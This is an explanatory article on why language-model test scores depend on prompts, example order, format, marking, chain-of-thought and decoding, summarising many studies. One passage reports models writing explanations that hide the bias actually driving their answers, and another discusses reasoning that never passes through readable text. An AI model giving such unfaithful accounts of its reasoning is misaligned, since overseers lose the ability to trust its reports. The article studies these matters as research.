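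The score for Oro rose much more gradually. A native speaker rated translations of one sentence and gave 0 out of 100 to the version produced with ten examples and 60 to the one produced with 250. Examples that shared words with the sentence to translate also worked better than random ones, by 7.2 points when the prompt held 50 examples. This suggests that much of the vocabulary came from the prompt, although Lu and colleagues present their explanations for both languages as hypotheses.

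Models can also learn from a prompt that explains something new. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write tasks that depend on unfamiliar material, such as the laws of a fictional country. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks when the prompt included the material. Without it, a model solved less than 1%.

### Which account fits which task

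Both accounts are right, for different tasks and sometimes different parts of the same task. Examples mostly point to an existing ability when the task is common in training text, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or translating from French. They teach when the answer depends on facts the training text lacked or barely covered, such as two people's private writing habits or much of the vocabulary of Oro. GPT-3's success at unscrambling words is still hard to classify, because its training could have included similar puzzles.

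Randomising the answers in the examples partly tests whether the examples teach the task. If the score stays high, the model cannot have needed those answers to learn it. A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because a model can score badly with wrong labels even on a task it can already do. For example, text-davinci-002 scored 22.5% with reversed labels on tasks it could otherwise do well. A prompt with no examples that works about as well is better evidence, and Reynolds and McDonell found one for translating French.

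## How much can wording, format and the order of examples change a score?

Anyone who writes a few-shot prompt has to choose the order of the examples and the words and punctuation around them. Most testers make these choices once and never vary them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) varied them one at a time in *Calibrate Before Use*, mostly with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model must label positive or negative. Guessing scores about 50%.

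One prompt contained two examples, a complaint about a Disney sequel and praise for an independent film. The model labelled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly when the complaint came first, but only 51.3% when the praise came first. With four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order. Someone who happened to pick the worst order would have concluded that the model couldn't tell praise from criticism.

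Zhao and colleagues also tried 15 formats, including conversations and imitation web pages. Some were better on average, but the score still depended heavily on the choice of examples in every format. Neither using 16 examples nor using a larger model reliably reduced the variation.

They traced the variation to three biases:

- **Majority label bias:** the model favours answers that are common in the prompt. On a test of factual recall, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
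- **Recency bias:** it favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative.
- **Common token bias:** it favours words that are frequent in its training text. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases mostly shift all of the model's answers in the same direction. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for both good and bad reviews, but a higher one for the good reviews. If the cut-off for calling a review positive had been 68% instead of 50%, the model would have scored 94%. It could already tell the reviews apart, but the 50% cut-off was a bad way to turn its probabilities into answers.

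### Dividing out the bias

Finding the best cut-off normally requires labelled reviews, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it without any by giving the model an input with no content. Their example prompt has one negative review ("Subpar acting") and one positive ("Beautiful film"), followed by "N/A" in place of the review to be labelled. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.

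The correction, which they call contextual calibration, divides the model's later probabilities by these:

corrected score(label) = p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a real review 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 43% and 57%, so the label changes to "Negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

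In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder symbol, though strings of random letters worked about as well. These are some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-3 model | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 175 billion | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| News topics | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
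| Encyclopedia topics | 2.7 billion | 0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 175 billion | 0 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Factual recall | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

The first row is a clear case of hidden ability. Dividing by a few fixed numbers can't teach a model anything about news, so the full GPT-3 must already have been able to classify many of the articles it got wrong. The encyclopedia topics show how a bias can hide the benefit of an example. Without the correction, adding one example lowered accuracy by ten points, because the model often repeated that example's topic. With it, the same example raised accuracy by 23 points.

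The last two rows are harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the ability to do better, or something other than a bias towards certain answers may have held it back.

### Good orders do not carry over

An order of examples that works well for one model can work badly for another, so testers can't count on finding one good order and reusing it. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked the 24 orders for each model, the correlation between the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. *Order Matters* (2025) also found it hard to identify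 orders that are good everywhere.

On some tasks, larger models' scores varied less. On film reviews, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) across orders and sets of examples was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest. On judging whether a sentence is subjective or objective, though, the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The smaller model varied less on that task, but only because it was guessing under almost every order.

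Zhao's correction raised accuracy in these tests too, but the variation between orders remained high. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues noticed that under most bad orders, the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. They therefore had the model write some practice sentences, labelled these using each order, and preferred the orders that produced the most balanced labels. Their measure of balance was entropy:

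entropy = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

An order that labels half of the sentences positive has an entropy of 0.69, and one that labels 90% positive has 0.33. On film reviews, choosing orders with high entropy raised the average accuracy of GPT-2's 0.8-billion-parameter version from 74.5% to 84.8%, close to the 88.9% of the best orders. The method uses no correct answers beyond the four in the prompt, so it avoids tuning the prompt on hidden test data. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common, so it could pick a bad order for a set of reviews that was 90% positive.

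### Instructions that make no sense

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether the meaning of an instruction matters. They wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some were sensible, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?" Others contained a different question, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

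T0++, a model fine-tuned on hundreds of written instructions, scored 78% without examples when there was a sensible question between the two sentences. It scored the same when the question was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored only 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a complaint about the inflections of Middle English replaced the question.

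GPT-3 was barely better than guessing on this task without examples. With 16 examples in the prompt, it scored about the same with sensible, misleading and irrelevant templates, but below 50% when the template contained only the two sentences. The answer words also mattered a lot. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a much smaller model, on the examples instead of prompting with them. After 32 examples, it scored 22.2 points lower if "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

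Instructions can still matter. When given no examples, T0++ did significantly better on average with sensible instructions than with any other kind, although some absurd ones worked just as well. But a model may have recognized a familiar task just from seeing two sentences followed by a yes-or-no answer, in which case a high score doesn't prove that it followed the instruction. A low score with a sensible instruction is also weak evidence that the model can't do the task, since people evidently can't tell how well a prompt will work by reading it.

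### Commas and tokens

How text is split into tokens can also make a task harder than it looks. GPT-3's tokenizer joins common runs of characters, including digits, so it might turn one four-digit number into a single token and split another after the second digit. The model then has to add the two numbers without receiving each digit separately, and their pieces don't line up.

Early users of GPT-3 reported informally that its arithmetic improved greatly when they wrote numbers with commas. A comma makes numbers split in the same place, so 2,431 and 5,876 both break after the thousands digit. GPT-3's low score on four-digit addition may therefore partly reflect how the numbers were split. The users' reports don't establish how large the gain was.

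Early users also found prompts that raised GPT-3's score on Word-in-Context, a test of word meanings, from chance level to over 70%. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed the test because it reads only from left to right. It still read that way with the better prompts, so this limitation can explain at most the remaining errors.

### One character between examples

Developers have since trained models on many kinds of instructions, which might be expected to make small details of format irrelevant. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. Their tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to mathematics, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science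 questions.

| Model | MMLU, worst character (%) | MMLU, best character (%) | ARC-Challenge, gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 60.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 | 80.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 78.6 | – |

GPT-4o, the only closed commercial model in the study, had the widest range on MMLU. But it averaged 69.3% over all the characters, so scores as low as the 33.0% it got with a question mark were rare. The gaps were also much smaller on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU.

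Su and colleagues then added a line to the prompt that named the separating character. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, which suggests that the model had often failed to identify where one example ended and the next began. The two Llama models gained only about three points.

### Is the marking to blame?

The variation could also come from the marking. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the possible answers, and others search the model's output for a fixed pattern. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form then gets no credit, so a new prompt may change the score by changing only the form of the answer.

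Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that the scoring method explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored answers by comparing probabilities, Gemma-2-9B's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one, the average score was 90.3% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, so the choice of template hardly affected how the models ranked. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge model.

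This casts doubt on part of Su and colleagues' result, since they used a standard test program without such a judge. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.2% in their tests and 82.6% in Hua and colleagues' tests, while Gemma-2-9B averaged 60.9% and 90.3%. The prompts also differed, so the marking may not explain the whole difference. But Su and colleagues' scores were clearly well below what these models could achieve.

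In Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the order of the examples changed which label the model preferred. Strict marking is a poor explanation for these results, because their program chose whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" was more probable and so never rejected a correct answer for being in the wrong form.

Hua and colleagues' own data also show that a model's average score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change. The score barely moves when about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Human markers gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions they checked. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came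 from particular wordings suiting particular questions, and a single wording was rarely the best or worst for all of them.

### Rewording each question

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested the marking explanation more directly. They reworded each question about 20 times, set the temperature to zero and used a lenient judge that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. All eight models they tested were open and had 7 to 34 billion parameters.

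Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems in the original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these best-case and worst-case scores averaged 74.7 points across all the models and tests.

Differences this large can't all come from rejecting "twelve" when the answer key has "12". But Phi-4's worst-case score of 38.2% is compatible with a high score on each rewording, and it isn't what the model would get on one badly worded test. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 rewordings would solve all 20 only 36% of the time.

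The best case can overstate what a model knows. Someone who saw 20 rewordings of a question with four options, and guessed at random each time, would be right at least once 99.7% of the time. Best-case scores of over 90% on MMLU are therefore little evidence of hidden knowledge. Mistral-7B's result on hard mathematics problems is more interesting, because the answers are difficult to guess. It solved 9.0% of the problems in the original wording and 46.6% in at least one wording.

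Some of the rewordings may have changed the problem. In one example, Phi-4 had to add up the thicknesses of four books, and it replied that there was not enough information. It may have been right, because the part of the rewording printed in the paper is a string of questions that gives no thicknesses. A language model had approved the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare its decisions, or the judge's, with those of people. When they used different models to write and approve the rewordings and mark the answers, the share of problems that changed from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, although the models under test were the same. Part of the measured sensitivity therefore depended on which models were used to measure it.

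Other scoring methods have similar weaknesses. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that when tests compare the probabilities of written-out answers, the phrasing of those answers affects the result, even for open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Giving each answer the score of its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between the models' results in English and Spanish. Language models used as judges also need prompts, and there is no obvious way to write them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features of the wording that predict how well different judges agree. Only strict requirements for the output format seemed to improve agreement, and that effect disappeared in a more controlled comparison.

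### What is known about newer models

Most of the 2026 research on prompt sensitivity uses small, open or old models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) covers 50 models, all open. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested medical questions on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and some older specialist models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside models with at most 4 billion parameters and found that prompts with the same meaning become less alike as a model processes them. Small differences in wording could therefore grow into different answers, but this finding may not hold for much larger models.

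In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Qwen-plus, on 12,000 instructions with ten rewrites of each. Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between rewrites. This is partly inevitable, since a task that averages 95 out of 100 has little room to vary. Some rewrites also added typing errors, vague conditions or irrelevant stories, so the test measured more than the effect of wording.

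*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models recalled facts about an invented universe. The prompt presented the facts as plain text, prose, a table or text with headings and bullet points. Up to roughly 64,000 tokens, recall was nearly perfect in every format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, and the best format for one model could be the worst for another. Format seems to have mattered mainly when a model was near the limit of what it could handle, so an easy test could miss the effect.

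*AlienBench* (2026), which tested the most capable models in any of these studies, asked for descriptions of alien creatures using six wordings of the prompt and had judges score their novelty. Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.80 to 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude had the higher average with the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra did when the prompt asked for a being that had "evolved" on its planet. Each average comes from only ten responses, so some of the difference is probably chance. The scores also measure novelty rather than correctness, so they give little evidence of how often a rewording would make either model fail a task it can do.

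## Why does writing out the steps make models solve more problems?

Even when a tester rewords a question, the model usually still has to answer it straight away. Having the model write out its working first is a bigger change, and players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon were among the first to try it. In mid-2020, few people had direct access to GPT-3, but anyone could pay to use it through the game. A Twitter user known as KaryoKleptid used it to hold dialogues in which GPT-3 broke mathematical problems into steps. In one, the model checked possible answers one after another, as a computer program would.

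Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which GPT-3 added up a list of numbers. Robertson ran two copies of the model in the game. One took the first number off the list, and the other added it to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct, although Robertson had to retry twice when the model gave no answer.

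GPT-3 made mistakes with larger numbers. When Robertson pointed out a forgotten carry and asked again for 455 + 38, it output 483 instead of 493, along with a claim that it had remembered to carry this time. After another correction, it got 278 + 56 and 245 + 76 right, then gave 1,241 for 115 + 23.

A commenter on the post warned that the human may be doing much of the work in demonstrations like this. The worry is reasonable here because Robertson divided up the task and corrected the mistakes. The dialogues are decent evidence that GPT-3 could carry out the separate steps, but weak evidence that it could have planned them.

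The idea reached the research literature in February 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell credited KaryoKleptid and Robertson. They argued that GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through a problem, so a short phrase might replace the human guide. One of their phrases was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They published examples but no scores, and GPT-3 got one of them wrong. Asked to find f(f(3)) for the function f(x) = x × x, it correctly wrote that f(3) = 9 but then gave f(f(3)) as 27 instead of 81.

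### A fixed amount of computation for each token

Reynolds and McDonell also explained why written steps might help. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a difficult sum. In GPT-3, this computation goes through 96 layers, each working on the results of the one before. If the model has to give its answer first, all the reasoning must fit into those 96 layers. A layer can do many things at once, but a step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for a later layer.

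Written steps get around this limit because each new token goes back into the first layer along with the rest of the text. An answer that comes after 100 tokens of working can depend on a chain of up to 101 × 96 = 9,696 layers. The text also acts as memory, since the model can use results it has already written.

Suppose the prompt asks for 2,748 + 5,256. The answer is 8,004. If the first number ended in 3 instead of 8, the answer would be 7,999, and every digit would be different. A model that answers immediately writes the 8 first, so by then it must have worked out whether a carry passes through all the other columns. If it writes out the steps, it can start from the right:

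- 8 + 6 = 14: write 4, carry 1.
- 4 + 5 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1.
- 7 + 2 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1.
- 2 + 5 + 1 = 8: write 8.

When a model writes out an addition step by step, each line needs only a small sum and a carry that the model can read from the line above. With examples but no written steps, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but usually failed on four-digit ones, so it could probably do the parts of the four-digit sums it got wrong. In principle, GPT-3's 96 layers are plenty for adding four-digit numbers, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel, but the model would have to have learned such a method in training.

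This limit is now called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a 2026 proposal to measure the longest chain of dependent computations that never passes through something a person can read, such as a written token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, from 2023, that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, can solve more kinds of problem the more steps they may write. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

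Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, compared the written text to the memory tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. They gave GPT-3 one example of a sorting procedure with every comparison and swap written out. The model then sorted a new, longer list the same way and correctly counted the swaps, which is hard to do without following the procedure.

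### From scratchpads to a single sentence

The first large experiments relied partly on training. In November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which called the written steps a "scratchpad". They fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Only models trained with the scratchpad had any real success on the longer numbers. The scratchpad also helped a model with 137 billion parameters calculate the value of a polynomial, even when the model only saw examples in its prompt.

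In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that examples in the prompt were enough to get models to work through many kinds of problem in steps. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Wei and colleagues put eight arithmetic word problems in the prompt with such steps written out, and tested several models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take two to eight steps. The largest version of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the problems, up from 17.9% without the written steps. The best earlier result was 55%, from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with a second trained model to check its answers.

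Four months later, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". The model first wrote its reasoning. A program then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and ran the model again to get an answer that was easy to mark.

These are some of the scores from the three studies, in per cent:

| Study | Model | Test | Answer only | With steps |
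|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues, examples in prompt | 137 billion parameters | Polynomials | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Nye and colleagues, fine-tuned | 137 billion parameters | Polynomials | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
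| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The last row covers everyday questions, such as where a person is likely to find an object. Asking for steps lowered the score slightly, perhaps because these questions depend more on knowledge than on calculation.

Solved examples also make a task clearer, but eight of them without steps raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8%, far below the 78.7% reached with the sentence. Making the task clearer therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. Kojima and colleagues also tried other wordings. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", the phrase from Reynolds and McDonell, scored 72.2%, and the single word "First," scored 77.3%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. The exact wording seems to have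 mattered much less than whether it got the model to write out its working.

Wei and colleagues used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to test other explanations for the improvement. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. This is good evidence that the benefit came from what the model wrote before answering, because the prompt contained the same reasoning whether it came before or after the answer.

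Models still gave many wrong answers when they wrote out the steps. Some came from arithmetic mistakes, which later systems reduced by having an outside program do the calculations. Other systems took a majority vote among the answers from several chains of thought.

### Why small models gained little

Adding steps to the examples lowered the GSM8K score of the smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion parameters, from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised the 62-billion-parameter version's score from 9.6% to 29.9%. It also lowered the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found the small models' chains of thought fluent but illogical.

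Errors also compound. If each step is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, then

p(all n steps right) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 95% of the time solves the problem about 77% of the time, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it about 17% of the time. A small model may therefore do better by guessing the answer than by writing a long explanation and building on its own mistakes. This calculation also helps explain why gains appeared so suddenly as models grew, since a moderate improvement in each step greatly raises the chance of solving the whole problem. It is a simplification, though, because a model can sometimes notice and correct an earlier mistake.

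Whether a model can write out the steps depends on its training as well as its size. The models that Nye and colleagues trained to add were far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, but they learned to use a scratchpad after seeing many examples of one. A prompt, by contrast, can only elicit steps that the model can already write.

### The tasks models were supposed to fail

In 2022, hundreds of researchers contributed to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, published that October by Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, focused on 23 tasks on which no earlier model result had beaten the average human rater. This set became known as BIG-Bench Hard. The original tests had asked for the answer alone. Suzgun and colleagues reran the tasks with three examples in the prompt, once with examples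 that gave only the answers and once with examples that wrote out the steps.

| | Average score, answer only (%) | Average score, with steps (%) | Tasks above the average rater, answer only | Tasks above the average rater, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion | 52.3 | 65.2 | 6 | 10 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 56.6 | 73.9 | 5 | 17 |

One task gives a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, and asks whether the last person is truthful. Codex scored about 52% when it had to answer immediately, hardly better than guessing, and about 95% when it wrote out the steps. Each person's honesty depends on the previous person's, so we would expect a large gain if writing out the steps helps by letting the model work through them in order.

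Of these experiments, this one most directly shows that earlier tests had missed an ability. Suzgun and colleagues selected tasks on which models had done badly, so some improvement on a second test was likely anyway, through luck or a newer model. But neither can explain the difference between the two columns of scores, which come from the same models and the same questions. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the original tests substantially underestimated what models could do.

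The results have limits. The average rater was not an expert, and the best raters averaged 94.4%. Writing out the steps also lowered some scores, including Codex's score for judging whether one event caused another, which fell from 63.6% to 54.0%. The models also had some help, because the people who wrote the examples had to show a sensible method for each task.

More detailed instructions can raise scores further. Jojic and colleagues raised the GPT-3 family's score on BIG-Bench's logical deduction puzzles from 32% to 76% with a long prompt that worked through one puzzle by assigning scores to objects and swapping them until every clue held. The procedure contained a bug but still worked most of the time. This is a less clear example of hidden ability than "Let's think step by step", because the prompt supplied the method.

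### Do the steps show the real reasoning?

A model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what actually determined its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In 13 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations to support it. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

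Training models specifically to reason may not fix this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who also works with Anthropic's reasoning-model team, said the chances that such training gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning are "not very high". His view is reported in NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a summary of Quanta Magazine's 2026 article of the same name.

This is a serious objection to reading a chain of thought as an accurate account of how a model reached its answer, but a much weaker one to the claim that writing out steps raises scores. The tests counted correct final answers, and the same model gave many more of them when it wrote steps first. If the model could already reach those answers without the steps, it should have scored just as well without them, and LaMDA should have done no worse when the explanation came after the answer.

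Both findings can be true because written steps can help a model without fully recording how it reached its answer. A person might do a sum correctly on paper and not mention that a friend suggested the method. Turpin and colleagues' results also mean that an explanation can lead a model away from a right answer, so a low score with written steps doesn't establish what the model can do either.

### Models that reason by default

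Developers eventually trained models to write out the steps without being prompted. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to math problems. On AIME, a difficult American high school math competition, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Unlike the gains from prompting, this gain has two causes, because the training changed the model's weights and also led it to write more steps before answering.

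Such training has made the famous sentence much less useful. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025) tested models 25 times on each of 198 very difficult science questions. Several ordinary models had higher average scores when asked for steps than when asked to answer directly, two of them by more than ten points. The gain over giving no instruction about how to answer was much smaller, because many of these models already wrote out steps unasked. Two OpenAI models trained to reason gained only about three points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three. Asking for steps also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer.

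The benefit also depends on the kind of question. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a 2025 conference paper by Sprague, Yin and colleagues, combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models. Written steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This fits the serial explanation, since recalling a fact takes few steps that depend on each other.

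The sentence therefore adds little for models that already reason, but writing out the steps still helps them. A tester who switches reasoning off, or cuts it short to save money, may miss much of what a model can do.

### What newer models can do without writing

Newer models can also do much more before they write anything. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models that had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right, whereas GPT-3, when given examples, had managed 29.2% of two-digit ones. Some of the models still failed at other kinds of arithmetic. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 90.6% of the four-digit multiplications right but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations.

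Combining facts is another test of unwritten reasoning. One question in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. These are the best scores for three models that had to answer at once:

| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
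|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started Gemini's answer for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

One more step can make a question much harder for a model. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. But it failed in all 128 attempts to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). In both cases the model can recall two facts in parallel and add them, but the second question also requires a lookup that can't begin until the sum is done. On larger sets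 of such questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum and 7.3% when it had to name the element with that atomic number.

Meaningless text now helps some models too, although dots didn't help LaMDA. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The numbers are the same for every question, so they can't store intermediate results as a written chain of thought does. They may give the model more room for parallel computation. But Baherwani and colleagues point out that extra tokens also change positions and attention patterns, so computation may not be the whole explanation. They also found that filler helps far less than written steps.

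How a model learned its facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written steps, the models failed when both facts were invented, but they could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training. A model can therefore know every fact a question requires and still fail if it has to answer without writing out the steps.

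## How much depends on how answers are drawn, and how many?

A prompt determines only how probable each answer is. A separate program turns those probabilities into text, and its settings can determine whether a model passes a test. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and each answer is a single token. At a temperature of 0, the program picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the answer is always wrong. At a temperature of 1, the answer is right 40% of the time.

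If a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 40%, greedy decoding will always be right, while sampling will be right only 60% of the time. Greedy decoding makes a test easy to repeat, but a model that gives a wrong answer slightly more probability than the right one will get the same score as a model that gives the right answer no chance.

With longer answers, greedy decoding can also miss the answer that is most likely overall. Suppose a model writes AB with a probability of 40%, BA with 30% and BB with 30%. Greedy decoding starts with B, because answers that begin with B have a combined probability of 60%, and it ends up with an answer that has a probability of only 30%.

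### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

Searching more thoroughly for the most likely text doesn't necessarily produce better writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 write 5,000 continuations of web page openings with each decoding method, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

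| Method | Repetitive passages (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | 0.28 | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, keeping 16 partial texts | 28.94 | 1.48 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22 | 22.73 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66 | 10.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.13 |

Greedy decoding got stuck in a loop in almost three-quarters of the passages. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. Better search can't solve this, because the model assigns the loops a higher probability than ordinary prose. People rarely keep choosing the most predictable next word for long, perhaps because they try not to state the obvious.

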